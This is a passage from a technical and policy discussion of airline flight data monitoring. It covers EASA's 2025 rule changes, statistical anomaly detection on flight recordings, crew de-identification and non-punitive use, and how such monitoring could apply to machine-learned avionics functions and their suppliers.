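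EASA's other answer is the minimum set of risks that it adopted in December 2025. The earlier text left operators to choose core events covering their main areas of interest and, as far as possible, the most significant risks that they had identified themselves. An operator that had not identified take-off performance as a risk could comply without monitoring it. Under the new text, according to EASA, a program should cover risk areas relevant to all aeroplane operators, as well as signs that an aircraft's airworthiness may be affected. The draft for aeroplanes, as EASA published it in 2024, named four risk areas:

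- running off the runway during take-off or landing;
- collision with another aircraft in flight;
- aircraft upset, meaning an unintended and dangerous attitude or speed;
- collision with terrain.

EASA's adopted list for offshore helicopters keeps aircraft upset and collision with terrain, but replaces the other two items with collision with obstacles and excursion from the area used for touchdown and lift-off.

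A long take-off belongs under the first heading in the aeroplane list, since an aircraft that fails to lift off in time runs off the end of the runway. But the draft names only a broad area, not the specific indicator the BEA had recommended. An operator could reasonably claim to cover that area by monitoring late touchdowns and aborted take-offs. The draft also limits the duty to what is possible with the available data and without "overly complex algorithms", and an operator might argue that calculating R requires such algorithms.

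Under a documentation condition, the operator should show the authority, on request, which types of occurrence its program monitors, including those that crews must report by law, and briefly describe the events or measurements it uses for each. This makes it easier for an inspector to find types of occurrence that have no event defined for them. EASA decided against extending the new conditions to voluntary programs because this might discourage operators from starting one.

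The minimum set of risk areas applies only to aircraft that received their first individual certificate of airworthiness on or after January 1, 2016. EASA chose the date because it judged that aircraft manufactured since then would need no equipment changes. Airbus stopped producing the A340 in 2011, so the condition does not cover the aircraft that prompted the BEA's recommendation. An airline would probably run a new algorithm on every aircraft that records the necessary parameters, but it does not have to do so for older ones. Even for newer aircraft, EASA's start date is January 2028, almost eleven years after the take-off at Bogotá.

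Catalogues and minimum lists widen an airline's search beyond the hazards it has thought of to those the industry has already experienced. They work best for hazards that have caused trouble before, such as long take-offs. To find a hazard that no operator has recognised, an airline needs a method that does not start from a definition, such as a statistical search for unusual flights. This need is greater for learned functions, because they have little service history from which to compile a catalogue.

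## Anomaly detection: finding deviations nobody defined

*Multiple Kernel Learning for Heterogeneous Anomaly Detection* (Das, Matthews and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of what a statistical search for unusual flights might find. In January 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific after worn threads failed in the mechanism that moved its horizontal stabiliser. An informal NASA study of recordings from similar aircraft showed that a query on a combination of parameters could identify aircraft with similar mechanical problems. The accident had already shown investigators where to look, whereas anomaly detection aims to find such combinations without that help.

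### Turning a flight into numbers

Two flights are comparable only if the same position in each recording corresponds to the same moment. Researchers therefore cut out one phase of the flight and align it on an event, such as touchdown or the application of take-off power. They sample each parameter at regular intervals and write all the values in one long row. With m parameters and n samples of each, a flight becomes a vector of d = m × n numbers:

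x = (x₁, x₂, …, x_d).

In *An Incremental Clustering Method for Anomaly Detection in Flight Data*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2020) used nine parameters over 90 seconds of take-off, which gives 810 numbers per flight. They standardised each parameter by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If airspeed averages 138 knots with a standard deviation of 5, a reading of 153 knots becomes 3. Without this step, altitudes in thousands of feet would swamp flap angles of a few degrees. The difference between two flights x and y is then the distance

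‖x − y‖ = √Σ(x_j − y_j)².

Anomaly detection still involves some expert judgement. Specialists helped choose the nine parameters used in that study from the 104 that the aircraft recorded, so a deviation that appears only in the other 95 can't affect the result.

### Kernel methods

NASA's method, multiple-kernel anomaly detection (MKAD), scores how similar two flights are instead of measuring the distance between them. A kernel is a function that takes two flights and returns their similarity, from 0 for none to 1 for the maximum. MKAD has one kernel, K_s, for switch settings that change in steps, such as flaps, and another, K_c, for continuous measurements such as airspeed. It takes a weighted average of the two:

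k(x, y) = ηK_s(x, y) + (1 − η)K_c(x, y), with η = 0.5.

The kernel for switches compares the order of the crew's actions. If two flights contain a and b actions, and the longest series they share in the same order has length L, then K_s = L/√(ab). Suppose one crew selects flaps 10, gear down, flaps 20 and full flaps, while another lowers the gear first and then selects the same flap settings. Each flight has four actions, and the longest shared series is the three flap settings, so the similarity is 3/√16 = 0.75. For continuous measurements, the software averages each parameter over successive time windows, replaces each average with one of ten letters according to its size, and compares the resulting strings the same way.

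A one-class support vector machine, an algorithm that draws a boundary around a set of examples, then selects reference flights xᵢ from the training data and gives them weights αᵢ. A flight's score is

s(x) = Σαᵢk(x, xᵢ) − ρ,

where ρ is an offset fixed in training. A negative score marks an anomaly.

Das, Matthews and colleagues tested multiple kernel anomaly detection (MKAD) on a US regional carrier's landings on one runway over a year. A data-quality filter cut about 3,500 flights to 2,500, and a stricter filter selected 500 of those for training. MKAD flagged 227 flights, about 9% of the 2,500. A specialist judged "a good number" of these operationally significant, but most were merely unusual. For instance, about 1% of crews lowered the landing gear before the first flap setting, which is an acceptable way to slow down. Other flagged flights came from particular aircraft with faulty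 sensors, which was useful for maintenance.

The significant flights included an approach that was still fast at 2,500 feet, another that strayed below the glide path, and a go-around, in which the crew abandoned the landing and circled back. A go-around is often the safest choice, so even a flight that a specialist considers significant may not have been flown unsafely.

Comparing flights in pairs also takes much more computation as the data grow. Five hundred flights make about 125,000 pairs, and 25,000 make over 300 million. Matthews, Das and colleagues, in *Discovering Anomalous Aviation Safety Events using Scalable Data Mining Algorithms*, continued NASA's work with algorithms meant for larger volumes of recorder data.

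### Clustering

MKAD treats normal flights as a single class, but an airline usually has several normal ways of flying, depending on the aircraft's weight, for example, or the departure route. ClusterAD, which Li (2013) developed in the MIT thesis *Anomaly Detection in Airline Routine Operations Using Flight Data Recorder Data*, allows for this by sorting flights into groups. Its version for whole flight phases counts each flight's neighbours:

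N(x) = the number of flights y for which ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε.

If a flight has at least a chosen minimum number of neighbours, it and its neighbours belong to a cluster. A flight with fewer neighbours is an anomaly unless it is close to a dense group. The analyst does not need to know the number of clusters beforehand.

Airlines keep collecting flights, and repeating the whole analysis each month takes time and memory. Zhao and colleagues therefore built an incremental version, which describes each cluster i by a multidimensional bell curve g with centre μᵢ, spread Σᵢ and weight ωᵢ. The anomaly score is the negative logarithm of a flight's probability density under all the clusters together:

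s(x) = −ln[Σωᵢ g(x | μᵢ, Σᵢ)].

The user decides what share of past flights should count as anomalies, and this fixes the threshold for new ones. When a batch of new flights arrives, the software moves each cluster's centre towards them:

μ_updated = (1 − w)μ_old + wμ_batch,

where w is the batch's share of all flights now in the cluster. If enough anomalies lie close together, they become a new cluster.

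Zhao and colleagues applied the method to 10,674 Boeing 777 flights that one airline made in 11 months, with the share of anomalies set at 0.1%. It flagged 14 take-offs. Five were high-energy, with a lot of power for a fairly light aircraft, and two were unusually slow and low. Three had strange angle-of-attack readings, probably from a sensor or recording fault. None of the flights had ended in an incident or accident, so there was no independent way to tell whether any of the 14 take-offs had been unsafe.

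The airline also made no major change to its procedures in those months. To simulate such a change, the researchers held back nearly all of one cluster and added it gradually, and the software detected it as a new pattern. A real drift would be harder to detect because it may begin with a few crews and blend into an existing cluster.

### Two methods and 25,519 landings

The most informative comparison is an early paper, *Comparison of Algorithms for Anomaly Detection in Flight Recorder Data of Airline Operations*, in which Das, Li and colleagues (2012) ran ClusterAD and MKAD on the last six nautical miles of 25,519 landings at one European airport. They also had the results of the airline's exceedance detection, which had found 729 flights with at least one event at the highest of three severity levels. These are the "severe" flights in the table.

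| Setting | ClusterAD | MKAD | Flagged by both | ClusterAD and severe | MKAD and severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 277 | 203 | 33 | 39 | 12 |
| 3% | 753 | 704 | 147 | 93 | 31 |
| 5% | 1,271 | 1,206 | 355 | 143 | 53 |
| 10% | 2,539 | 2,483 | 955 | 220 | 86 |

At the 10% setting, ClusterAD flagged 220 of the 729 severe flights (30%), about three times the 73 or so expected in a random draw of 2,539 landings. MKAD flagged 86, only slightly more than the roughly 71 expected by chance. ClusterAD responds to large deviations in continuous parameters, as most exceedance definitions do, whereas MKAD gives more weight to the order of switch settings.

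Anomaly detection is meant to find what the thresholds miss, so a small overlap with exceedance detection isn't necessarily a failure. The researchers therefore reviewed some of the flagged flights with specialists. Both anomaly detection methods flagged one approach at every setting, while exceedance detection recorded only minor events. The aircraft began the approach slowly, the pilot added a lot of power, and the speed then stayed high and unsteady. The specialist thought the crew might have misjudged the aircraft's energy and that the same approach could lead to an overrun on a shorter runway. Ideally, the crew would have gone around.

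Other flagged flights were harmless. One had no exceedances and was unusual mainly because of strong winds. Another had switched from the right runway to the left, which often happens when controllers rearrange traffic. Some recordings were corrupted, with missing values or a constant offset. The published cases were chosen as representative examples rather than at random, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of false findings.

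Both methods also missed flights that the thresholds caught. The two missed flights with the most severe exceedances had brief, specific deviations. In one, the nose rose too quickly at landing, and the researchers had not included pitch rate in their parameters. In the other, the airspeed was too high at two checkpoints but looked normal over the whole approach.

Anomaly detection can miss brief deviations when it scores a flight by its distance from the average. If a flight is represented by 810 standardised numbers, with each parameter sampled once per second, its squared distance from the average flight, Σx_j², is typically about 810. A parameter that is off by four standard deviations for three seconds contributes only 3 × 4² = 48, while five parameters that are off by two standard deviations for a minute contribute 300 × 2² = 1,200. Long, mild deviations can therefore outweigh short,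 severe ones, and a hard landing takes less than a second. An airline that replaced its threshold events with this kind of anomaly detection would lose some of its most serious findings.

### Reconstruction by neural networks

An autoencoder is a neural network with two parts. The encoder E compresses a flight's d numbers into a much smaller set, and the decoder D tries to rebuild the flight from them. Engineers train both parts on many flights to make the rebuilt flight x̂ = D(E(x)) as close as possible to the original. The anomaly score is the average squared error:

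s(x) = (1/d)Σ(x_j − x̂_j)².

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each flight's data and then tries to rebuild it. The compressed version can't hold every detail, so the network has to rely on regularities. If crews normally extend the flaps as the speed falls, it can rebuild most of the flap positions from the speed. When a crew extends them late, the rebuilt flight shows the flaps moving at the usual time, and the difference from the recorded data is large. An analyst can see which parameter produced the error and when. The compression has to be tight because a network with too much capacity may rebuild odd flights as accurately as ordinary ones.

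*Improving Variational Autoencoder using Random Fourier Transformation* (2026) applies a variant of this to final approaches. A variational autoencoder compresses each flight into a probability distribution instead of a fixed set of numbers. The data consist of ten recorded quantities, including position, speed and control surfaces, and contain anomalies in flap deployment, flight path and speed. Specialists had identified the flap anomalies, which are delays of about 160 seconds, but the network was trained without the labels. Researchers can use such labels to count hits and misses, which most of the earlier studies could not do. However, the labels cover deviations that specialists already knew to look for, and airlines could write threshold events for all three kinds of anomaly. Detecting them would be weak evidence that the network can find a hazard nobody has recognised.

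Maintenance records offer a more independent check than a specialist looking at the same traces as the algorithm. *Pneuma* (2026) is a collection of 71,451 QAR flight records from December 2021 to June 2026, linked to documented aircraft faults. One of its three benchmark tasks is unsupervised anomaly detection. The symptoms can be subtle, such as a delayed response or a disagreement between sensors, and they vary with the phase of flight. However, these are equipment faults, so good results would not show that a method can recognise unsafe flying.

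### Rare, abnormal and unsafe

All three families of methods measure how much a flight differs from others, but analysts want to know whether it was abnormal or unsafe. A flight is *rare* if few others in the data resemble it, *abnormal* if the crew or the aircraft departed from what the procedures and circumstances called for, and *unsafe* if it carried an increased risk of an accident. These properties often occur together, but none of them guarantees another.

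| Case | Rare | Abnormal | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flown approach to an unusual airport | Yes | No | No |
| Landing gear lowered before the flaps | Yes | No | No |
| Automatic landing in fog on one autopilot | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Nose held up too long after touchdown | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose an airline makes 10,000 approaches, nearly all on the standard 3-degree path, and 20 to an airport where the published path is 4.5 degrees. At a ground speed of 140 knots, an aircraft descends at about 740 feet per minute on the first path and 1,120 on the second. If the standard deviation of descent rates is 100 feet per minute, the rates on the steeper path are almost four standard deviations from the average throughout the approach. A method that assumes a single kind of normal flight would probably flag all 20 approaches, even if every crew flew perfectly.

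Das, Li and colleagues avoided this problem by studying one airport, but a similar one arose with visual landings. About 12% of the landings were visual, meaning the crew flew by sight instead of following the instrument landing system. At the 10% setting, MKAD flagged 47% of these landings and ClusterAD flagged 39%. Some may have been poorly flown, since a visual approach leaves more to the pilot's judgement, but it is unlikely that nearly half of the visual landings deserved investigation.

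Clustering can learn to treat an airport's steep approach as normal, because 20 similar approaches are enough to form a cluster. It can also hide a bad habit, because the software has no information that would distinguish a shared mistake from a shared procedure. In the incremental method, a flight needs only about five close neighbours to start a new cluster, so if a handful of crews make the same mistake in the same way, the software could classify their flights as normal.

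Das, Li and colleagues give the example of pilots who hold the nose up too long after the main wheels touch down, which risks a hard impact when the nosewheel drops. This practice is unacceptable but fairly common, so a statistical method may miss it. Updating the model with these landings makes the problem harder to detect. Suppose 9,000 landings average four seconds between main-wheel and nosewheel touchdown, and the next 3,000 average six. If the new landings have a weight of w = 0.25, the centre of the cluster moves from 4 to 4.5 seconds, and a six-second delay looks less unusual. A fixed threshold at six seconds would have counted more and more events.

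Analysts can still find a common hazard if they examine the clusters as well as the anomalies. An airline specialist who looked at Zhao and colleagues' three take-off clusters found signs of double rotation, in which the nose comes up in two movements instead of one, in two of them. The researchers recommended a closer analysis to find out why and whether procedures or training should change. Examining only the 14 flagged take-offs would not have revealed this, because the model had learned the pattern as normal.

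### The cost of expert review

An analyst reviewing a threshold event knows where to begin because the event has a name, such as excessive speed at 1,000 feet. An anomaly has only a number, so the analyst has to find out which parameters made the flight unusual, check whether the sensors were working, and look for an explanation in the weather, the traffic or the aircraft's weight. Das, Li and colleagues had left wind out of their parameters and had to check it separately to explain the windy approach. On another flight the pilot briefly selected an inappropriate autopilot mode, and the reviewers had no hypothesis about why.

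Staff time can therefore determine the threshold. Zhao and colleagues suggest setting the share of anomalies partly by the number of flights an airline can review in a month. At an airline with 1,000 flights a day, a setting of 0.1% produces one flight to review each day, and 1% produces ten. If each review takes an hour, the 1% setting needs more than one full-time analyst. In the 2012 comparison, a stricter setting missed more of the severe flights. At 1%, ClusterAD flagged 5% of the severe flights, with about seven reviews for each one found. At 10%, it flagged 30%, with about twelve reviews for each. Flights ranked below the cut-off go unexamined, although the cut-off does not mark the point where risk begins.

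Better displays can shorten each review. Li built tools that plot a flight against the normal range and show where the flight falls outside it. Specialists who tried them in a study of 10,528 Airbus A320 flights found them effective. Janakiraman's method marks the moments in a flight when an adverse event became more likely, but it learns from flights already labelled as having had that event, so it can't explain an anomaly that nobody has named.

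Somebody who knows the operation still has to decide what an anomaly means. The UK CAA describes a "flight operations interpreter", usually a current or recently retired pilot who knows the airline's routes, procedures and aircraft. Such people are much harder for an airline to find than extra computing power. In *Training requirements for FDM analysts*, an EU-funded study for EASA, Cuesta, Olivera and colleagues (2024) consider operational knowledge as important as programming skill. They warn that more data can overload analysts with irrelevant information, and that outside companies may lack crew reports or details of particular routes.

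A method that flags strange inputs to a learned function would have the same difficulty on a larger scale. At ten images a second, the runway-position network would process 1,800 images during a three-minute approach. Flagging 0.1% of them would give about two per approach, or 1,800 a day across 1,000 approaches. Grouping the flagged images by approach would help, since consecutive images are much alike, but there could still be far more than a small team can examine.

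The network does not necessarily fail on rare images. It may place a runway correctly despite unfamiliar markings, yet make errors in low sun, which it encountered often in training. The designer would also need a different baseline from the one in the incremental method. If the software kept updating what it treats as normal, it would gradually accept the distribution shift that the designer wants to detect. It must instead compare new images with the data used for approval, which must stay fixed.

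Reviewing the flagged images takes knowledge of both flying and the network. A pilot can recognise glare or a snow-covered runway but can't tell why the network responded badly to it, and an engineer who can investigate the network may not know the airport. Learned functions have an advantage over crews when the aircraft has a sufficiently accurate independent position, because software can subtract it from the network's estimate to measure the error directly. Specialists could then start with the approaches where the network was wrong, whether or not the images were unusual.

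## Non-punitive use and the protection of data sources

A recording can show that a crew extended the flaps late, but it rarely shows why. *Breaking the Silos* (2024), a guide from the European Operators Flight Data Monitoring forum (EOFDM), says that flight data alone reveal at best what happened, and that analysts need other information to work out the reason. The crew often has that information, but whether pilots share it depends partly on how they expect the airline to use it, so airlines decide in advance how the data may be used.

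### What the promise covers

Under non-punitive use, the airline does not use flight data to discipline a pilot, and a regulator may agree not to use them for penalties. The airline can still correct the problem, for example by briefing the pilot or arranging extra training. The UK CAA advises airlines to always do this constructively.

Non-punitive use is easy to confuse with confidentiality, anonymity or immunity. The table shows how each applies to a crew that flew an approach 21 knots too fast.

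| Term | Meaning | Consequence for the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Non-punitive use | Nobody uses the program's data to punish | The pilot may get extra training but not a suspension |
| Confidentiality | Only a few trusted people can learn who flew | The gatekeeper knows the name, but the pilot's manager does not |
| Anonymity | Nobody can learn who flew | Nobody can ask the crew what happened |
| Immunity | The pilot escapes punishment whatever the evidence | Even an inspector who watched from the cockpit could take no action |

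An FDM program normally offers non-punitive use and confidentiality while analysts examine a flight, and moves towards anonymity once they finish. It does not offer immunity. The US rule, for instance, restricts only the use of FOQA data, so an FAA inspector who watched a fast approach from the cockpit could still act on it.

CHIRP, a UK program for confidential safety reports, defines confidentiality differently, as the removal of details that identify people and companies. For readers of its published reports, that comes close to anonymity.

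### The gatekeeper and de-identification

The gatekeeper is the trusted person who alone may link recorded data to a named crew. In the arrangement that the FAA describes, this is typically a captain who flies ordinary schedules and whom the pilots' association has chosen. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. When the software first processes a recording, it hides any data that could identify the crew.
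2. A monitoring team of airline staff and pilots' representatives reviews the events without knowing who flew.
3. If the team needs an explanation, it asks the gatekeeper, who has to agree before anyone contacts a pilot.
4. The gatekeeper looks up the crew through secure access that lasts for a limited period, and normally speaks to them in person.

An airline might count every bank angle above 45 degrees to follow the trend, but ask the gatekeeper to contact the crew only when the angle reaches 60 degrees. The UK CAA's guidance allows a third party to act as gatekeeper if both staff and management accept that person. The gatekeeper passes on the crew's explanation without their names.

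The limited period in which the gatekeeper can identify crews has to be long enough for the analysts to finish their work. EASA's time limits for offshore helicopters allow up to 37 days between a flight and the validation of a significant event. If the gatekeeper's access expired after 30 days, the gatekeeper could no longer identify some crews by the time the analysts had questions for them.

De-identification means removing every element that could link data to a particular flight, date or crew. Deleting names is not enough, because anyone with the airline's roster can look up who flew each flight. Suppose an event report gives only the airport and the month. If the airline lands there twice a day, about 60 flights fit the description. If it lands there once a week, only four or five do, and a remark about snow on the runway might narrow those to a single flight.

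The same details help analysts explain an event. They need the date to look up the weather, and EOFDM lists the crew's training and their flying over the previous 72 hours as useful context. An airline therefore has good reason to keep these details during the analysis and remove them afterwards. The UK CAA recommends keeping the full dataset until the review and any action are complete, then keeping a reduced one to track long-term trends.

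### Agreements with pilots and limits on regulators

The UK CAA expects airlines to set out how they will use and protect flight data in a document that management and the crews' representatives both sign. It should state who may see the data, how long the airline keeps them, when they lead to a briefing or training, and when confidentiality may end. The representatives also take part in assessing the data and considering recommendations, so pilots help run the program. The US FAA calls an airline's agreement with its pilots' union "crucial" for winning pilots' support.

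An agreement of this kind binds the airline but not the regulator. US airlines can obtain protection from their regulator, the FAA, under section 13.401 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The airline submits a plan for its program, and if the FAA approves it, the FAA does not use the program's data for enforcement, including against individuals. In return, the airline reports what corrective action it is taking and gives the FAA aggregate data (summary statistics from many flights), which lets the FAA see national trends.

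Outsiders might also obtain the data from the regulator. A federal statute and its implementing rules in 14 CFR part 193 allow the FAA to withhold safety information that companies have submitted voluntarily. The FAA order *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)*, which covers a related program for employees' safety reports, explains that the agency must first find that the information merits protection. The information is then exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, subject to stated exceptions. As a simpler safeguard, the FAA advises airlines to remove their own identity from aggregate FOQA data before the data leave their premises, which leaves the agency with no airline name to disclose.

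European rules, including the UK CAA's *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, require airlines both to run a program and to protect the sources of its data, so a British or EU airline that ran a punitive program would be breaking the same rule. In the US, programs are voluntary, and airlines that run one get protection from enforcement in return.

### When protection ends

The US protection does not extend to criminal or deliberate acts. Under the UK CAA's guidance, the signed agreement defines when confidentiality may end because of "gross negligence or significant continuing safety concern". CASA, the Australian regulator, consulted on draft conditions that list gross negligence, recklessness, and wilful and deliberate misconduct as exceptions.

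"Continuing safety concern" is the broadest of these grounds because it does not depend on fault. A conscientious pilot who keeps landing too far along the runway despite extra training could fall under it.

Who decides matters as much as the wording. CASA's draft gives the decision to a person the airline has named in advance for this purpose. EAFDM's *Good Practice on the Oversight of Flight Data Monitoring Programmes* (2015), written by a voluntary group of European authorities, allows for sanctions based partly on FDM data in cases of gross negligence or continuing concern. The airline's safety manager must assess the case first, and the decision must follow the airline's established procedures.

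Accident investigations take precedence over FDM agreements. Under the UK CAA's guidance, the de-identification arrangements may not cover recordings that investigators need. Crews are also responsible for reporting serious incidents, and if FDM reveals one they did not report, they should report it afterwards. The event then enters a second system with its own confidentiality rules.

Courts can have wider access to recorded data. ICAO guidance published by Uniting Aviation limits the use of cockpit voice and image recordings to safety-related purposes but makes an exception for criminal proceedings, so authorities can use them after a hijacking, for example. Part 193 gives an airline limited protection in a civil case because it restricts only what the FAA releases. The airline still has the original recordings, and a court may order it to produce them. Under CASA's draft, the regulator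 likewise keeps its power to demand documents from an operator by formal notice.

Members of the public also ask for safety records. In March 2007 someone complained to the ICO, the UK's information-rights regulator, after a public authority withheld documents about incidents involving British Airways flights. The complainant argued that the public interest favoured full disclosure because passengers' safety appeared to have been in jeopardy. The dispute concerned incident records in general, but the argument would apply just as well to a list of severe FDM events.

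Pilots fear that being identified could expose them to more than the loss of their jobs. *Detrimental Effects of Identifying Crew Members*, a leaflet from the international federation of pilots' associations (IFALPA), cites the 2004 murder of an air traffic controller by a bereaved relative after the mid-air collision at Überlingen. Routine flight data seldom attract as much attention as a major accident, but an airline cannot know in advance which recordings will become important in an accident case.

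### What Decision 2025/020/R changes on crew identity

The decision keeps the existing arrangement but tightens it in several places. First, an airline's compliance-monitoring function, which checks whether the airline follows its own procedures, should now also audit the FDM procedures that protect crews' identities. EASA describes this as reinforcing internal controls.

The decision also covers people outside the FDM team who use flight data. The gatekeeper protects very little if a department studying fuel consumption can open the same recordings with the crew's details attached. EASA therefore recommends that anyone who uses FDM data for another purpose follow procedures that protect crew identity. Where a data source needs protection, the airline's safety policy should apply it consistently.

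Another change aligns FDM with Regulation 376/2014, the EU law on occurrence reporting, which protects people who report safety problems. An unstable approach may appear both as an FDM event and in the crew's report, so conflicting rules would leave the crew unsure which applied. The regulation also defines "just culture" for the EU as one in which front-line staff do not face punishment for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but the organisation does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

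EASA also clarified the rule on when an airline may lift protection. The 2024 draft referred to conditions under which "protection of the information source may be withdrawn", which respondents found unclear. The final text instead says "flight crew identity may be disclosed". This is narrower because disclosure ends only confidentiality, while readers could have taken the draft to end every protection at once, including the one against punishment.

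Some operators wanted looser rules. One comment was that small airlines cannot conceal identities because everyone involved in operations inevitably sees identified data. EASA replied that even an airline with few pilots should restrict access to authorised staff. Another comment was that processing helicopter data quickly could make it harder to protect crews. EASA considered delay unnecessary because the aim is to prevent misuse, such as punishment or uncontrolled circulation of identified data, and access rules can do that.

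Airlines can choose whether to give pilots individual feedback. For those that do, EASA's helicopter guidance favours reports that pilots can read confidentially and that compare their flying with procedures rather than with their colleagues' flying.

### Whether protection makes monitoring possible

A pilot who fears punishment can choose not to file a voluntary safety report, but the aircraft records a fast approach whether or not the crew consents, so recording itself does not require protecting crews. However, a program also needs three things that crews can withhold: their union's agreement, their explanations, and their normal way of flying.

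Punishing crews for what flight data reveals may make flying less safe. Go-arounds, for instance, are easy to identify in the data. If an airline penalized crews for them, some might continue an approach that they should have abandoned. The airline would then record fewer go-arounds even though its landings had become more dangerous.

Most of the evidence concerns agreement with unions. In 1997, US airlines and pilots' representatives agreed that unresolved data protection was holding programs back. This is fairly good evidence of an obstacle, although both sides also stood to gain from legal protection. European experience is consistent with this evidence. EASA says its provision on crew identity has applied for more than ten years, with very few reported difficulties in reaching agreement with crews' representatives. This shows that airlines can combine protection with monitoring, but not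 that monitoring would fail without protection. A stronger test would compare similar airlines with different levels of protection and measure how often crews explain events when asked.

The main objection is that protection can hide a pilot who repeatedly performs poorly. Suppose an airline's 1,000 pilots each fly 200 approaches a year, with two pilots on each approach, making 100,000 approaches in total. If 1% of these produce a high-speed event, the airline has about 1,000 events a year, and a typical pilot is on board for two of them. Now suppose one pilot has events on 5% of approaches, or ten a year. The airline's total rises to about 1,008, and nobody would notice the increase, because the total typically varies by about 32 by chance.

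If each pilot had a permanent code in the data, those ten events would stand out. When pilots average two events, chance would produce ten or more for only about one pilot in 20,000. An analyst would still have to check whether the pilot flew more often to difficult airports. But a gatekeeper who can access identities for only 30 days would usually miss the pattern, because the pilot flies about 16 approaches in that time and averages fewer than one event.

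IFALPA's *Deidentified Accident Reporting* says that naming individuals in an occurrence report has no safety benefit. That is plausible for a published report, whose readers can learn from a description of the pilot's experience and actions. The claim would not hold inside an airline, where someone needs to know whether ten events involved ten pilots or one.

A code that only the gatekeeper can match to a pilot's name would deal with much of the problem. The gatekeeper could notice the repetition and arrange training, and managers would learn the name only if the concern continued. But the code would also create a lasting record of one person's flying, which a court might demand. Airlines and unions have to weigh that risk against the risk of leaving a struggling pilot without help.

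### Who is exposed when the subject is a model

A frozen network needs no protection from punishment, because it gives the same output for the same image whether or not anyone is recording, but its supplier and the airline using it may need protection. "Supplier" here means the company that trained the network and, if different, the design approval holder, which answers to the regulator for the approved design. The supplier may fear lawsuits, lost sales or the loss of its approval, and the airline may fear having to stop using the function.

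The crew is also still in the recording. To judge the runway-position function in use, an engineer compares its estimate with an independent position and looks at what the pilots did next. There are four possible results:

| | Crew followed the estimate | Crew overrode the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate correct | Normal use | Too little trust, or another reason to leave the path |
| Estimate wrong | Function error and possible over-trust | Function error that the crew caught |

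Every cell describes the crew as well as the function. Suppose the estimate is wrong on 100 of 10,000 approaches, and crews override it on 80 of those and on 200 of the other 9,900. In hindsight, 200 of the 280 overrides, or 71%, were unnecessary. If the airline punished crews for these, they might override the function half as often in every situation. They would then catch 40 of the wrong estimates instead of 80, and follow 60 instead of 20. Non-punitive use is therefore at least as important for crews here as in ordinary FDM.

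Camera images are hard to de-identify. An engineer can delete the date and flight number from a file, but the picture may still show the airport's layout, the runway number, the weather and the angle of the shadows. Anyone with a flight schedule might be able to identify the flight. The engineer can't blur these details, because they may have confused the network. If images go to the supplier, the agreement with the pilots would have to cover the supplier's staff as well as the airline's.

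### Protection or disclosure for suppliers

Regulators could extend FDM's protections to suppliers by not penalising a company for faults it finds and reports through in-service monitoring, and by not releasing its reports to the public. The best argument for this is that a supplier can avoid learning about problems far more easily than a pilot can. The supplier helps decide what data the function outputs for recording, designs the out-of-distribution score, and may be the only company able to explain a strange result.

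Suppose that looking for faults beyond what the rules require is worth b to the supplier, because it can fix them before an accident. Let c be the cost if what it finds leads to a lawsuit or penalty, and q the probability of that. The supplier gains from looking only if

b > qc.

With b at €1 million and c at €20 million, looking pays when q is 4% but not when it is 6%. Legal protection lowers q. It could also encourage suppliers to share early, ambiguous findings, such as a slight rise in errors in low sun. Those findings might alert other companies to a weakness in their own networks. US law already protects voluntary safety information to encourage people to provide it.

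The opposite answer is to require disclosure, because the thing being monitored is a product. A regulator doesn't need the supplier's consent, since it can make recording and reporting a condition of approval, and manufacturers already have to report certain defects. There is also no monitored person who might behave differently out of fear.

The case for disclosure is especially strong for networks because an error in one version affects every aircraft that carries it, whereas a pilot's bad habit affects only that pilot's flights. If 500 aircraft each make four approaches a day, they make 60,000 approaches during a 30-day delay in telling airlines about a fault. A fault that appears once in 10,000 approaches would occur about six more times in that period.

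De-identification also works differently for machine learning findings. An airline can usually correct a procedure without knowing which pilots revealed the problem. But if it removed the supplier's name and the model version from a finding, other airlines would not know whether their own aircraft had the fault.

I think the better rule is to disclose validated safety findings, at least to the regulator and to every airline that uses the same version. Airlines can't guard against a fault they don't know about. But a duty to report findings does not make a supplier look for them, and it may discourage the supplier from looking closely. Protection from penalties makes more sense for exploratory analysis that no rule requires.

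Even then, a regulator could promise a supplier less than it promises pilots. It could agree not to fine the supplier for a fault the supplier reported, but it could not let crews keep using the function in low sun after learning that the function fails there. Such a restriction might cost the supplier more than a fine, but its purpose would be corrective, like extra training for a pilot. A supplier that knew of a dangerous fault and concealed it would have no claim to protection, just as a grossly negligent pilot has none now.

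## Evidence that flight data monitoring works, for crews and for automated systems

Nobody can count the accidents that FDM has prevented, so the evidence that it works is indirect. The most convincing evidence comes from hazards that airlines have found in their data and then corrected. Falling event rates are weaker evidence because they are harder to interpret, and comparisons of accident rates are weaker still.

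### Hazards found and corrected

The General Accounting Office's 1997 report, reprinted by Flight Safety Foundation, describes an unnamed airline that had more exceedances when its crews flew by sight than when they flew on instruments. Its training managers then reconsidered how much emphasis to give each kind of flying. Other airlines had generally relied on the pilot's judgement to decide whether to inspect an aircraft after a hard landing. They began using the recorded data, which gives better information about the force of the impact.

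The Air Line Pilots Association, a US pilots' union, compared FOQA data with air traffic control's radar and radio records. This let it document how controllers' handling of flights had caused unstable approaches, in which the aircraft nears the runway with the wrong speed, descent rate or configuration. Similar evidence prompted the FAA to install a glideslope, a radio beam that guides aircraft down at the correct angle, on a runway at one airport.

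These cases show that routine recordings can lead to corrections, including some that no single crew could have made. But airlines and unions chose which cases to report, and the General Accounting Office's examples include the finding and the response but not the event rate afterwards. We therefore can't use them to estimate how often monitoring finds a serious hazard or how much the corrections improved safety.

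### Falling event rates

Some of the clearest before-and-after figures come from business jets. Under the corporate FOQA program (C-FOQA), operators send their recordings to an outside company, which removes identifying details and combines the data. By June 2004, five operators with nine aircraft had committed to the program's trial. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the rate of unstable approaches fell from 12.8% in 2006 to 4.5% in 2009. Darby (2013) reported that in 2011 this rate was at its lowest in six years, and that event rates in general were still declining.

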